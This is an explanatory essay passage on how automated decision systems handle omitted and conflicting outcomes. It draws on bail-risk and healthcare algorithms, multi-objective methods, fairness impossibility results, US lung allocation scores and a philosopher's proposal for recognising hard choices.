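Even when setting bail, New York judges might have worried about new crimes, although the law didn't ask them to. The researchers had trained their algorithm only on failure to appear, so they checked how it would affect rearrests. With the same number of people in jail, it would have reduced all rearrests by 11.1%, rearrests for violent crimes by 15% and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. Leaving rearrests out of the target didn't make the algorithm worse than judges on any of these outcomes.

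This happened because defendants who are risky in one way tend to be risky in others, whereas the teachers' effects on test scores and behaviour were almost unrelated. Of the released defendants in the top 1% of predicted risk for missing court, 4.8% were rearrested for one of the most serious crimes, compared with 1.9% of all released defendants.

But leaving violent crime out of the target still made the first algorithm less effective at reducing it. When the researchers trained an algorithm to predict murder, rape and robbery instead, it reduced rearrests for those crimes by 57.3%, over four times as much as the first algorithm did. It also did better than judges on failure to appear, though not as well as the first algorithm. Both algorithms therefore beat the judges on both outcomes, but neither beats the other on both. The choice between them depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared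 with a violent crime.

Racial equality is another outcome the target left out. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people judges jailed, and would have made up 90.1% under the algorithm. To prevent this increase, the researchers ranked defendants separately by group and stopped jailing black or Hispanic defendants once the number from that group matched the judges' total. This barely increased missed hearings compared with the original algorithm. They also tried a stricter rule, under which no minority group could have a larger share of the jail population than of all defendants, who were about 82% black or Hispanic. This reduced the minority share of people in jail and still led to fewer missed hearings than the judges' decisions. However, equal shares are only one idea of fairness, and some reasonable measures of it are incompatible with each other.

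The study's main estimates hardly changed between the working paper and the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. The published summary gives reductions of 24.7% in crime, with jailing held constant, and 41.9% in jailing, with crime held constant, compared with 24.8% and 42.0% in the working paper's summary. "Crime" is a misleading word for the New York results, since it means failure to appear unless the researchers specify otherwise.

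Some outcomes are missing from the analysis. The data didn't include whether defendants had jobs or families, so the table treats every jailing as equally harmful. If the algorithm jailed a defendant who then lost a job and a home, instead of one who had no job, the number in jail would stay the same. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in a 1981 experiment in which eight of 16 Philadelphia judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing other aims successfully would have had no reason to change.

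That inference is weak, because judges can follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge may expect less blame if a released defendant commits a crime after an algorithm recommended release. The Philadelphia judges could have followed the guidelines for the same reason, even if they had been right to consider a defendant's family before.

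### Judges who override the score

The New York gains come from a simulation in which the algorithm's decisions are final. Real judges can usually reject its advice, and they might reject it because they know about something the algorithm leaves out.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations about releasing defendants in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone didn't make a judge look worse. Overriding the algorithm increased misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides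 at random. The version for the *Review of Economic Studies* also reports the 90% figure.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. So human oversight can add relevant information that an algorithm lacks, but most judges in this city made poor use of what they knew.

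Angelova and colleagues also looked for omitted payoff bias. They got similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. They didn't count harm to the defendants whom judges kept in jail, except by holding the number of releases constant. Under their standard, a judge who released a single parent instead of someone with a slightly lower risk would have made a mistake. The law in that city supports this standard, because it allows judges to consider personal circumstances only as evidence of risk, but a critic of the law could reject the standard.

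Giving professionals a score can also affect an outcome that the score doesn't measure. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary offenders, and some saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. Seeing the estimate reduced the probability of a prison sentence for affluent offenders from 59.5% to 44.4%. For relatively poor offenders, it increased the probability from 45.8% to 61.2%. Testing only the risk estimates would not have revealed this difference, because it arose from how the judges used them.

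### When is it safe to leave an outcome out?

Leaving an outcome out of the target makes no difference when the options are equally good on that outcome. If two drugs have the same side effects, a doctor can choose between them on survival alone. Omission also does little harm if the option that is best on the target is usually also good on the omitted outcome, as with the different kinds of misconduct in New York. A correlation between the target and the omitted outcome isn't enough to establish this, as a study of American health care shows.

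In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex health problems. The hospitals wanted to help the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which is easier to find in insurance records than need. Cost seems a sensible proxy because sicker patients generally need more expensive care.

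But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it underestimated how ill black patients were. Among patients with scores just high enough for automatic referral to the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

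The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The predictions of cost were already accurate, so the hospitals needed a different target, rather than better predictions, to close this gap.

Cost and need rose together within each racial group, but the same cost corresponded to a different level of need in each. Anyone relying on a proxy therefore has to compare it with the omitted outcome separately for each group the decision affects. They also have to check how well the proxy works for people near the cut-off, since one that distinguishes the healthy from the very ill may be useless for choosing between two patients who are both quite ill.

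A proxy that passes these tests may fail them later. Before the prizes began in the Kenyan schools, exam results probably reflected, at least partly, how much pupils had learned. Once teachers could earn money from the results, they found a way to improve them without improving results on other exams. Defendants' records are harder to change in this way, but a hospital that earned money for each patient in an extra-care programme would have a reason to record more chronic illnesses.

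Both teams could check for harm only because somebody had recorded the outcome that the algorithm's target left out. Kleinberg and colleagues had arrest records, and Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and test results. No one in New York had recorded which defendants lost their jobs while in jail, so the bail study couldn't show whether the algorithm would have led to more or fewer job losses.

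## How can an automated system choose when outcomes conflict?

Even if the clinic's software targets every important outcome, it still needs a rule for choosing when they conflict. Policy A adds 60 survivors, 40 patients living independently and 20 whose wishes the staff follow. The figures are 20, 60 and 40 for B, 40, 20 and 60 for C, and 35 on every metric for D. The choice among these four policies depends on which rule the software uses.

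| Method | What people have to supply | Choice among the four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for each metric | A, B or C, but never D |
| Floors | A minimum for each metric | D, if every minimum is 30 |
| Best worst score | A common scale for the metrics | D |
| Strict priority | An order of importance | A, if survival comes first |
| Pareto methods | Only the metrics | All four |

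### Weighted sums

Weighted sums are popular because they combine several rewards into one, so programmers can use standard learning methods. But no set of weights ranks D first, even though no other policy dominates it, so a designer could try thousands of weightings and never find it.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that weighted sums can reach every policy on the Pareto frontier if the possible results form a convex set, which means that any average of two possible results is also possible. The results in the clinic's table do not form a convex set, because none of the four policies produces the result halfway between A and B, which is 40, 50 and 30.

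The clinic could produce it by assigning each patient to A or B at random. Randomizing among A, B and C would give the clinic an average of 40 on every metric, which beats D's 35. In general, weighted sums miss only policies that some random mixture dominates.

The blind spot also appears when programs learn by trial and error. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) uses a game in which a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasure is worth more, but each step costs a point. The game has ten trade-offs in which neither treasure nor time can be improved without worsening the other. A program trained with 11 different sets of weights found only the two at the extremes.

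The Chebyshev method avoids this limit in principle. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best result on each metric, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the clinic's table, the best result on every metric is 60. With equal weights, the method selects D because its largest shortfall is 25, compared with 40 for each of the others. If survival has three times the weight of the other metrics, the method selects A. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example in which weighted sums miss one of three undominated policies and a version of the Chebyshev method finds all three.

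But a program may fail to learn a policy that its scoring rule could select. The Chebyshev method found only three of the ten trade-offs in the submarine game, and in Shah and Jeewa's second task it found fewer than the weighted sum did. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version of the method works better than weighted sums when the frontier isn't convex, but still has trouble when the frontier also has gaps.

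### Is a good average enough?

If the clinic can mix policies at random, it has no reason to use D unless it cares about something besides average results.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to evaluate uncertain results. A system can average the results and then score the average, maximising u(E[G]), or score each result and then average the scores, maximising E[u(G)]. Here G is the list of results, u is the scoring rule and E is the average. The two methods always agree if u is a weighted sum, but they can disagree otherwise.

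Suppose the clinic scores its results by the lowest of the three metrics, and each January it chooses A, B or C at random for all of that year's patients. Its long-run average is 40 on every metric, so scoring that average gives 40. But the lowest metric in any single year is 20, so the yearly scores average 20. D scores 35 either way. If a large clinic instead chose at random for each patient, every metric would be close to 40 each year, and the random choice would beat D under both methods.

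A patient usually has only one chance at treatment. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) argues that patients should therefore want the system to score each possible result before averaging the scores. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) recommends the same for critical uses such as cancer detection. For repeated decisions such as investments, it recommends scoring the average result instead.

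The clinic's table doesn't contain enough information to do this for patients. Compared with D, the mixture gives a patient a slightly better chance of each benefit. But a patient who cares most about surviving *and* going home needs to know how often the two happen together. If D tends to give both benefits to the same people and the mixture doesn't, that patient could reasonably prefer D.

Random assignment also means that two patients in the same condition can get different care for no medical reason. Grand-Clément points out that randomised policies may be hard to explain in healthcare, because they leave part of the decision to a random number generator. Using A, B and C in successive months would avoid random assignment but would still be unfair, because patients admitted in a B month would have a lower chance of survival than those admitted in an A month.

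Some decisions require attention to both the average and the single case. Mertens and colleagues imagine three employees who share three tasks involving toxic substances. The most skilled employee does the most toxic task and absorbs an average of 17.5 units a day, while a second employee absorbs 10 on another task. If they swapped tasks one day in four, their long-run averages would be almost equal, at about 14.7 and 14.5. But on those days the second employee would absorb 28 units, and in the model immediate harm rises most steeply at around 25. A schedule based only on long-run averages would not account for that danger.

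### Floors and worst scores

A floor is the minimum result a policy must reach on a metric. If the clinic requires at least 30 on every metric, only D qualifies, because each of the others scores 20 on at least one. The choice depends heavily on where the clinic sets the floor, since all four policies meet a floor of 20 and none meets a floor of 36. A policy with results of 29, 60 and 60 would fail a floor of 30, although most people would prefer it to D.

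Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that setting boundaries can be more robust than maximising a score when people are uncertain, disagree or try to cheat. They compare this to the law, which prohibits some acts without trying to work out the best one. They add that boundaries work less well if too many people push against them. For example, a hospital that gets no credit for exceeding a minimum standard may aim to score just above it.

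The clinic also has to decide whether each policy must meet the floors or only the average result must. Suppose it wants as many survivors as possible, with an average of at least 30 on each of the other two metrics. Its best option is to assign 75% of patients to A and 25% to C, which gives 55 extra survivors, 35 more patients living independently and 30 more whose wishes the staff follow. That is 20 more survivors than under D, although neither A nor C meets the floors on its own.

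*Maximin*, which selects the policy whose worst score is highest, needs no floor. It also selects D if the clinic uses the table's counts unweighted. But if the committee gives following one more patient's wishes half the weight of one more survivor or one more patient living independently, D's worst score falls to 17.5, and B and C tie for first place with worst scores of 20.

Maximin also ignores everything except the worst score. It ranks D equal to a policy with results of 60, 60 and 35, even though that policy dominates D. Grand-Clément shows that choosing the highest total among tied policies solves this problem. But maximin also ranks D above a policy with 60, 60 and 34, and breaking ties can't change that ranking.

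*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses a compromise called the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts a policy's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest score the largest weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A, B and C score 34 each and D wins with 35. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, A, B and C score 37 each and D comes last. A, B and C always tie because the function doesn't distinguish a 60 on survival from a 60 on independence. That makes sense if the three numbers are the incomes of three people with equal claims, but a clinic may well think that survival matters more.

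Another option is to multiply each policy's scores. Economists call the product *Nash welfare*. A, B and C each get 48,000 (60 × 40 × 20), and D gets 42,875. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that weighted sums can't represent either Nash welfare or maximin. An advantage of multiplying is that changing the units in one column doesn't affect the ranking. But counting all survivors instead of *extra* survivors could change which policy ranks first, because it changes the starting point.

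### Strict priorities

A lexicographic system needs only the order of importance of the outcomes. It selects A if survival comes first, B if independence comes first and C if patients' wishes come first. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) notes that people generally find it much easier to rank objectives than to give them exact weights. But not every set of objectives has a natural order, and the researchers tested two orders because part of the ranking was unclear.

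Real results also rarely tie exactly, so if survival came first, the second and third metrics would hardly ever matter.

Programmers often allow some slack for this reason. The algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action whose result on the first objective is within a small tolerance of the best. It then looks for the best of those actions on the second objective, and so on. Someone has to choose the tolerance, though. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *LPPG-RL* that existing methods for learning with strict priorities either depend on tuning such thresholds or work only in discrete settings.

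Slack can also make the choice depend on an option that isn't chosen. Suppose the clinic puts survival first and independence second, and accepts any policy within 40 survivors of the best. All four policies qualify, so it chooses B for its 60 patients living independently. If a fifth policy offers 80 extra survivors and no other benefits, the cut-off rises from 20 extra survivors to 40. This excludes B and D, so the clinic switches to A.

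It is also difficult to put priorities into a single reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose research ideas and scores them on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it meets on the whole list. This is meant to focus training on the primary items once an idea meets nearly all of them. But an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items gets 7, while one that meets all five primary items gets only 5.

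Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a case in which a single reward can't work and a system needs a two-part reward. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble that avoids it. In symbols, if o† is the terrible outcome and p and q are any gambles without it, then

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q for every ε greater than 0

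where ≺ means "is worse than". This violates continuity, so no single utility can represent it, but a pair of numbers can. The terrible outcome gets (−1, 0) and every other outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. The average of the first number is then minus the probability of the terrible outcome. The system compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties.

A prescribing program that gave strict priority to avoiding fatal overdoses would reject a drug that raised the risk of one even slightly, however many more patients the drug cured. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities are suitable only when people can't trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

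They also compare strict priorities with penalties and constraints, using the example of a route past a dangerous area. Adding a penalty for danger, or a constraint that allows a small amount of it, produces a shorter route that cuts through the area. A strict priority on safety, or a constraint that allows no danger, produces a route around the area.

Strict priorities violate only the continuity axiom, while a constraint on an average can also violate independence. With strict priorities, there is always a best policy that specifies a single action for each situation and is best from any starting point. With a constraint, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the mixture of A and C, and may depend on how common each starting situation is. Whether one patient gets surgery could therefore depend on what kinds of patients the clinic usually admits.

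### Computing the frontier

Pareto methods return every undominated policy and leave the choice among them open. Comparing the clinic's four policies is trivial, but a realistic policy specifies a treatment for each kind of patient. With ten kinds of patient and three treatments, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible policies.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, found a way to avoid checking them all in a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action affects both the immediate results and the situation that follows. They showed that if the system may randomise, the possible average results form a solid shape with flat faces, and each corner comes from a policy that doesn't randomise. The policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one choice, such as the treatment for one kind of patient.

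Their algorithm starts with any set of positive weights and finds the best policy for it, which is one corner of the frontier. It then evaluates the neighbouring policies, which each differ from this one in a single choice. The example with ten kinds of patient has only 20 of them. The algorithm discards any neighbour that another neighbour dominates, works out which of the faces that meet at this corner belong to the frontier, and moves on to the other corners of those faces. It stops when it has explored every corner of the frontier.

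*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves similar results for systems that run indefinitely and are judged by long-run averages. It also shows that if a score improves whenever any metric does, the system can maximise the score by mixing no more fixed policies than there are metrics. A clinic with three metrics, for example, would need to mix at most three policies.

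Neither method would return D, because both allow random mixtures of policies, and a mixture of A, B and C dominates D. A hospital that refuses to randomise would need to search only fixed policies.

These methods also require the designers to know how likely each action is to lead to each result. If they don't, the program has to learn by trial and error. Pareto Q-learning does this by keeping several possible combinations of results for each action, instead of one score. It found nine of the ten trade-offs in Shah and Jeewa's submarine game, but they couldn't use it on their second task because that task had too many combinations of situation and action to store.

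Siddique and colleagues note that the frontier can grow exponentially, which makes it impractical to list every policy on it for large problems. They instead train one neural network that takes the outcome weights as an input, so users can change them without retraining the network. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) searches for large gaps in the frontier found so far and trains nearby policies to fill them.

Keeping many policies is useful when nobody knows in advance which trade-off people will want. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of designing a drug that should kill bacteria, have low toxicity and be cheap to produce. A company might accept more toxicity in a drug for a deadly infection than in one for a mild infection. The frontier shows how much each reduction in toxicity would worsen the other outcomes, but someone still has to choose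 a point on it. Kloumann and Tygert call the frontier an incomplete solution because choosing among its points is itself the question of fairness.

### Fairness measures that conflict

The clinic might one day find a policy that is best on all three of its metrics. But some measures of fairness are mathematically impossible for any realistic system to satisfy together.

Suppose a tool flags defendants it predicts will be rearrested if released. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who would be rearrested. The tool's *precision* is the share of flagged people who would be rearrested. Its *miss rate* is the share of people who would be rearrested that it doesn't flag, and its *false positive rate* is the share of people who would not be rearrested that it flags. It seems fair for a tool to have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate for every group.

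Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% for both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of the row above) | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total, at 60% precision | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Would not be rearrested | 500 | 700 |
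| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person in the first group who would not be rearrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged as such a person in the second group. The same steps work for any numbers. In a group of N people with base rate *p*, the tool correctly flags *p*N(1 − miss rate). Multiplying this by (1 − precision)/precision gives the number of people it wrongly flags. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)N people who would not be rearrested gives

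false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or flags nobody who would be rearrested. Better data can't remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions practically perfect. But the base rates could be misleading, because if police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the rates will differ even when both groups behave the same way.

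*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists related results. For example, when groups have different base rates, equal error rates conflict with flagging the same share of each group. They also conflict with *calibration*, which requires a given risk score to mean the same probability in every group.

These proofs apply to exact equality, and allowing small differences between groups can reduce the conflict considerably. Suppose the tool's precision is 65% for the first group and 55% for the second, and its miss rates are 45% and 35%. The false positive rates are then about 30% and 23%, so the gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several conflicting measures at once.

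*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to the tool. A designer could then adjust the rewards for complying until both groups had the same base rate, which would allow equal error rates and equal precision. But if complying is generally harder for one group, the rewards would have to differ between the groups, which is another inequality.

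A designer who must prioritize one measure can base the choice on the tool's purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second examination. In detention decisions, a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter more. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated.

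Dai and Xiao think designers should keep conflicting measures of fairness instead of looking for one correct definition. They argue that each measure represents a view that some people hold, and that several together capture more of what "fair" means than any one can. For example, a defendant who would not have offended has good reason to care about false positives, as a future victim does about false negatives. Removing either measure would hide one of these interests.

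They also argue that training a model on conflicting measures makes it more reliable on new data, but their evidence for this is weaker. One of their examples is a program that learned to label objects in images and estimate their distance at the same time. Those tasks can interfere with each other during training, but a program could in principle do both perfectly, which isn't true of the fairness measures.

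The case for *reporting* several measures is stronger. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies that report only one measure can hide the trade-off users most need to see. It describes an attempt to make hiring data fairer by equalising the groups' base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but a gap of about 10% remained when researchers checked against data from an audit of employers.

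The bail example shows how a single measure can mislead. Suppose a court wants to reduce the first group's false positive rate from 40% to 17%, to match the second group's, while keeping precision at 60%. The tool would then wrongly flag 86 people in the first group instead of 200, which would look like a pure improvement to anyone who saw only false positive rates. But it would correctly flag only 129 of the 500 who would be rearrested, so its miss rate would rise from 40% to 74%.

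## Who should decide when no set of weights is clearly right?

Each method in the previous section requires people to choose something, such as weights, minimums or an order of importance. American transplant hospitals already depend on such choices, because software ranks the patients waiting for lungs by a score that combines several goods.

### Ranking patients for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, used to sort lung patients into ordered groups. One group was patients who had the donor's blood type and were at hospitals within 250 nautical miles, according to the *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. A medical score ranked patients only within each group, so a patient 260 nautical miles away could rank below a much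 less urgent one 240 nautical miles away.

Since March 2023, each patient waiting for a lung transplant has had a composite score out of 100, in which great urgency can make up for distance. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the points available before and after a change that took effect in May 2026.

| What earns points | Maximum before | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|
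| Short expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match hard to find | 15 | 14.17 |
| Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

The maximums don't show how quickly patients earn the points. For survival after a transplant, each extra year a patient can expect to live, up to five, earns 4.72 points. Joining the list before 18 is therefore worth as much as four extra years of expected survival. For urgency, the formula for patients aged 12 and over is

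points = 23.61 × (25ᵏ − 1)/24, with k = 1 − *d*/365

where *d* is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Someone who can expect to live for half the year gets only 3.9 points, a sixth of the maximum. The formula keeps most of the points for patients who are close to death, which is a value judgement that the weight of 23.61 doesn't reveal.

Valapour and colleagues describe how OPTN chose the original weights. It ran several rounds of an exercise that inferred people's priorities from their choices. The exercise gave biology 15% of the score and "patient access", which covers children and past donors, 20%, though the final score gave patient access 25%. OPTN's lung committee wanted more analysis before setting the weights for urgency, survival after a transplant and distance, so it also looked at how different weights would affect patients.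 *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021) describes a public dashboard where anyone could change the weights and see the new ranking.

The score seems to have helped. HealthDay's *Use of Composite Allocation Score for Lung Transplant Wait List Improves Outcomes* (2025) reports a study that found substantially better results for waiting patients in the score's first year, although comparing different periods can't rule out other causes. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* concludes that access appears to have improved for women and short patients, but that patients with blood type O are still at a disadvantage.

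### Five points for distance

In October 2025 HRSA reported that more lungs had gone to patients out of order since the composite score began. OPTN's board wanted to make offers easier to arrange, so it raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and cut all the other weights in proportion. It also replaced the scale that converts distance into points, which mattered more than the new weight.

The weight on distance rose by half, but the penalty for being 1,000 nautical miles from the donor instead of 400 rose about sevenfold. Under the old formulas, the more distant of two otherwise identical patients scored about 1.3 points less, and now scores 9 points less. To make up the difference, that patient once needed about three more months of expected survival after a transplant, and now needs nearly two years more.

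The lung committee was still reviewing preliminary simulations on 30 October, according to OPTN (2025), and the board voted three weeks later. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says the committee's medical experts unanimously opposed the change. However, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of the board meeting, all the committee's members were uncomfortable with changing the score at that point, partly because fewer lungs were already being allocated out of order, but they also voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that the change was the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. Their simulations suggested that it would greatly reduce travel and avoid most of the harm to children and patients with blood type O, though short patients might still lose out.

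In the public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argue that the change will hurt older patients with scarred lungs, who may need organs from further away. They add that hospitals could already refuse distant offers. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, objects that each repair creates a new problem. Patients with blood type O received fewer transplants after the score began, so the network raised their points to 5 in September 2023. The latest change reduced those points to 4.72 so that distance could count for more. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also criticised the lack of evidence and the use of an emergency procedure, which allowed the board to act before asking for public comments.

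Some of this dispute is about facts. Better simulations could show how many more patients will die waiting under the new weights, and how many fewer lungs will be allocated out of order. But they can't show how much longer a patient has to live after a transplant to justify flying the lungs another 600 miles. The board will have to answer that question again, because its resolution expires after twelve months unless the change is made permanent.

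### Choosing a rule from the frontier

Distance raises the same problem for livers. Offering livers to sicker patients anywhere in the country makes a patient's location matter less, but the livers spend longer in transit and may deteriorate. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used a simulation based on historical US records to test hundreds of versions of seven kinds of rule. One version ranks every patient in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor.

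For each version, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, how far the livers travelled and how sick the recipients were. They then plotted the results to show which versions were dominated, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

This is a sensible division of work because software can simulate hundreds of rules, which no committee could do by hand, while people decide how many deaths they would accept to make access more equal. Once they have chosen a rule, the software can immediately rank patients for each new liver. The lung committee used simulations for a similar purpose, but it was choosing among a few options in a hurry.

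Policymakers might study the plot for months and still not think either of two rules is better. If they pick one anyway, the software will apply it to every liver as though its weights were correct. Some philosophers think software should instead detect when a choice is hard.

### Can software recognise a hard choice?

Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that it currently can't. Wang calls this the *identification problem* and says it arises because AI agents choose by looking for the best option.

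A program that maximises a weighted sum can only rank policy A above policy B, rank B above A, or score them equally. With a weight of 0.34 on survival, for instance, A scores 0.4 points higher than B. The program selects A, just as it would if the lead were 40 points, and its output can't show that the committee couldn't rank the two.

Pareto methods don't solve this, because they return many easy choices along with A and B. For example, B doesn't dominate policy F, which helps only with patients' wishes, but hardly anyone would choose F. The Pareto frontier can also include two policies that a committee considers exactly equal. Checking whether the program's choices vary isn't enough either. An even split between A and B could mean that the choice is hard, but it could also mean that the program rates them equally or lacks information.

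Language models are a more difficult case for Wang because they can produce text that describes a choice as hard and explains why. Wang replies that such a model is predicting text, not weighing objectives of its own. That matters if we want to know whether the model deliberates, but a clinic that only wants a warning could use the model's answer if it were accurate. Wang doubts it would be, because records of people's choices rarely show whether they found two options equal or hard to rank, and few people are used to making the distinction. Wang adds that no study has shown that language models can make this distinction, but that isn't evidence that they can't. A developer could test a model by asking it to compare A with B, and then A+ with B.

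Some evidence suggests that AI models mostly favor one side where people are divided. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared how people and leading AI models made ten choices between pairs of values. Among people who gave the same answer whichever option came first, the majority ranged from 52% to 74%. Where most of the models' answers agreed with the human majority, the models' majority ranged from 87% to 99%. Most of the models' answers went against the human majority on three of the ten choices, including the one between honesty and equity, which divided people the most. These figures aren't conclusive, because a model could choose the same side every time and still describe the choice as hard.

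Wang gives three reasons to care about the identification problem:

- Software with one exact set of weights misrepresents people whose values have no exact exchange rate. This would be true even if every expert agreed, with complete certainty, that a choice was hard.
- People may not trust an agent that never finds anything hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If the student had found this easy, we would think there was something wrong with him.
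- Software that learns from people's choices can misread them. If the committee picks A, it may have preferred A from the start, picked at random, or come to prefer A after long discussion. The record looks the same in each case.

The third reason matters for the clinic because a program that treats a random pick as a preference will infer that the weight on survival is above 1/3 and use that weight in later decisions.

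### A jury of weights

Wang suggests a remedy based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that a choice is hard when reasonable rankings differ. The software would use several scoring rules with slightly different weights instead of one. If every rule ranks the same option first, the software would choose it. If every rule scores the options equally, it would report a tie. If the rules' results conflict, it would report a hard choice.

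The clinic's policies illustrate this. As before, A's lead over B depends only on the weight given to survival. A+ is A with one more survivor.

| Weight on survival | A's lead over B | A+'s lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −8 | −7.8 |
| 0.3 | −2 | −1.7 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 16.6 |

If the jury's weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, every member prefers A and the choice is easy. If they run from 0.2 to 0.5, the members disagree, so the software reports a hard choice. They still disagree about A+ and B. By the small-improvement argument, this means the original choice was hard rather than tied, because a small improvement would have broken a tie. Policy A would need more than 40 extra survivors to win over the member with a weight of 0.2.

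So the software can identify hard choices, but only after someone has decided which weights are reasonable. A committee that can't agree on one weight may find it easier to agree on a range. But a small change to the range can change which choices count as hard. Raising the lowest weight from 0.33 to 0.34 would make the choice between A and B easy, and it is difficult to see what could justify one limit over the other.

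The jury would also report many choices that don't matter. Suppose two policies differ only in that one has an extra patient living independently and the other has an extra patient whose wishes the staff follow. Members who weight these outcomes differently will disagree, although nobody needs a meeting to choose between the policies. Wang accepts that hard choices can be trivial, such as whether to go to Lisbon or Barcelona on holiday, and that picking at random is fine in such cases. The software would therefore also need to report how much is at stake, perhaps by giving the largest lead that any member gives either policy.

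Wang presents the idea as a concept and doesn't test it. It would be slower and more expensive than a single scoring rule.

### Picking an option or forming a preference

Suppose the software classifies A and B as a hard choice. It could toss a coin, or drop every member of the jury but one. Wang says neither would resolve the choice, because resolving it means forming a preference through deliberation. Sartre's student might think about what kind of person he wanted to be and come to care more about the war. A coin toss would give him an answer but wouldn't change his priorities.

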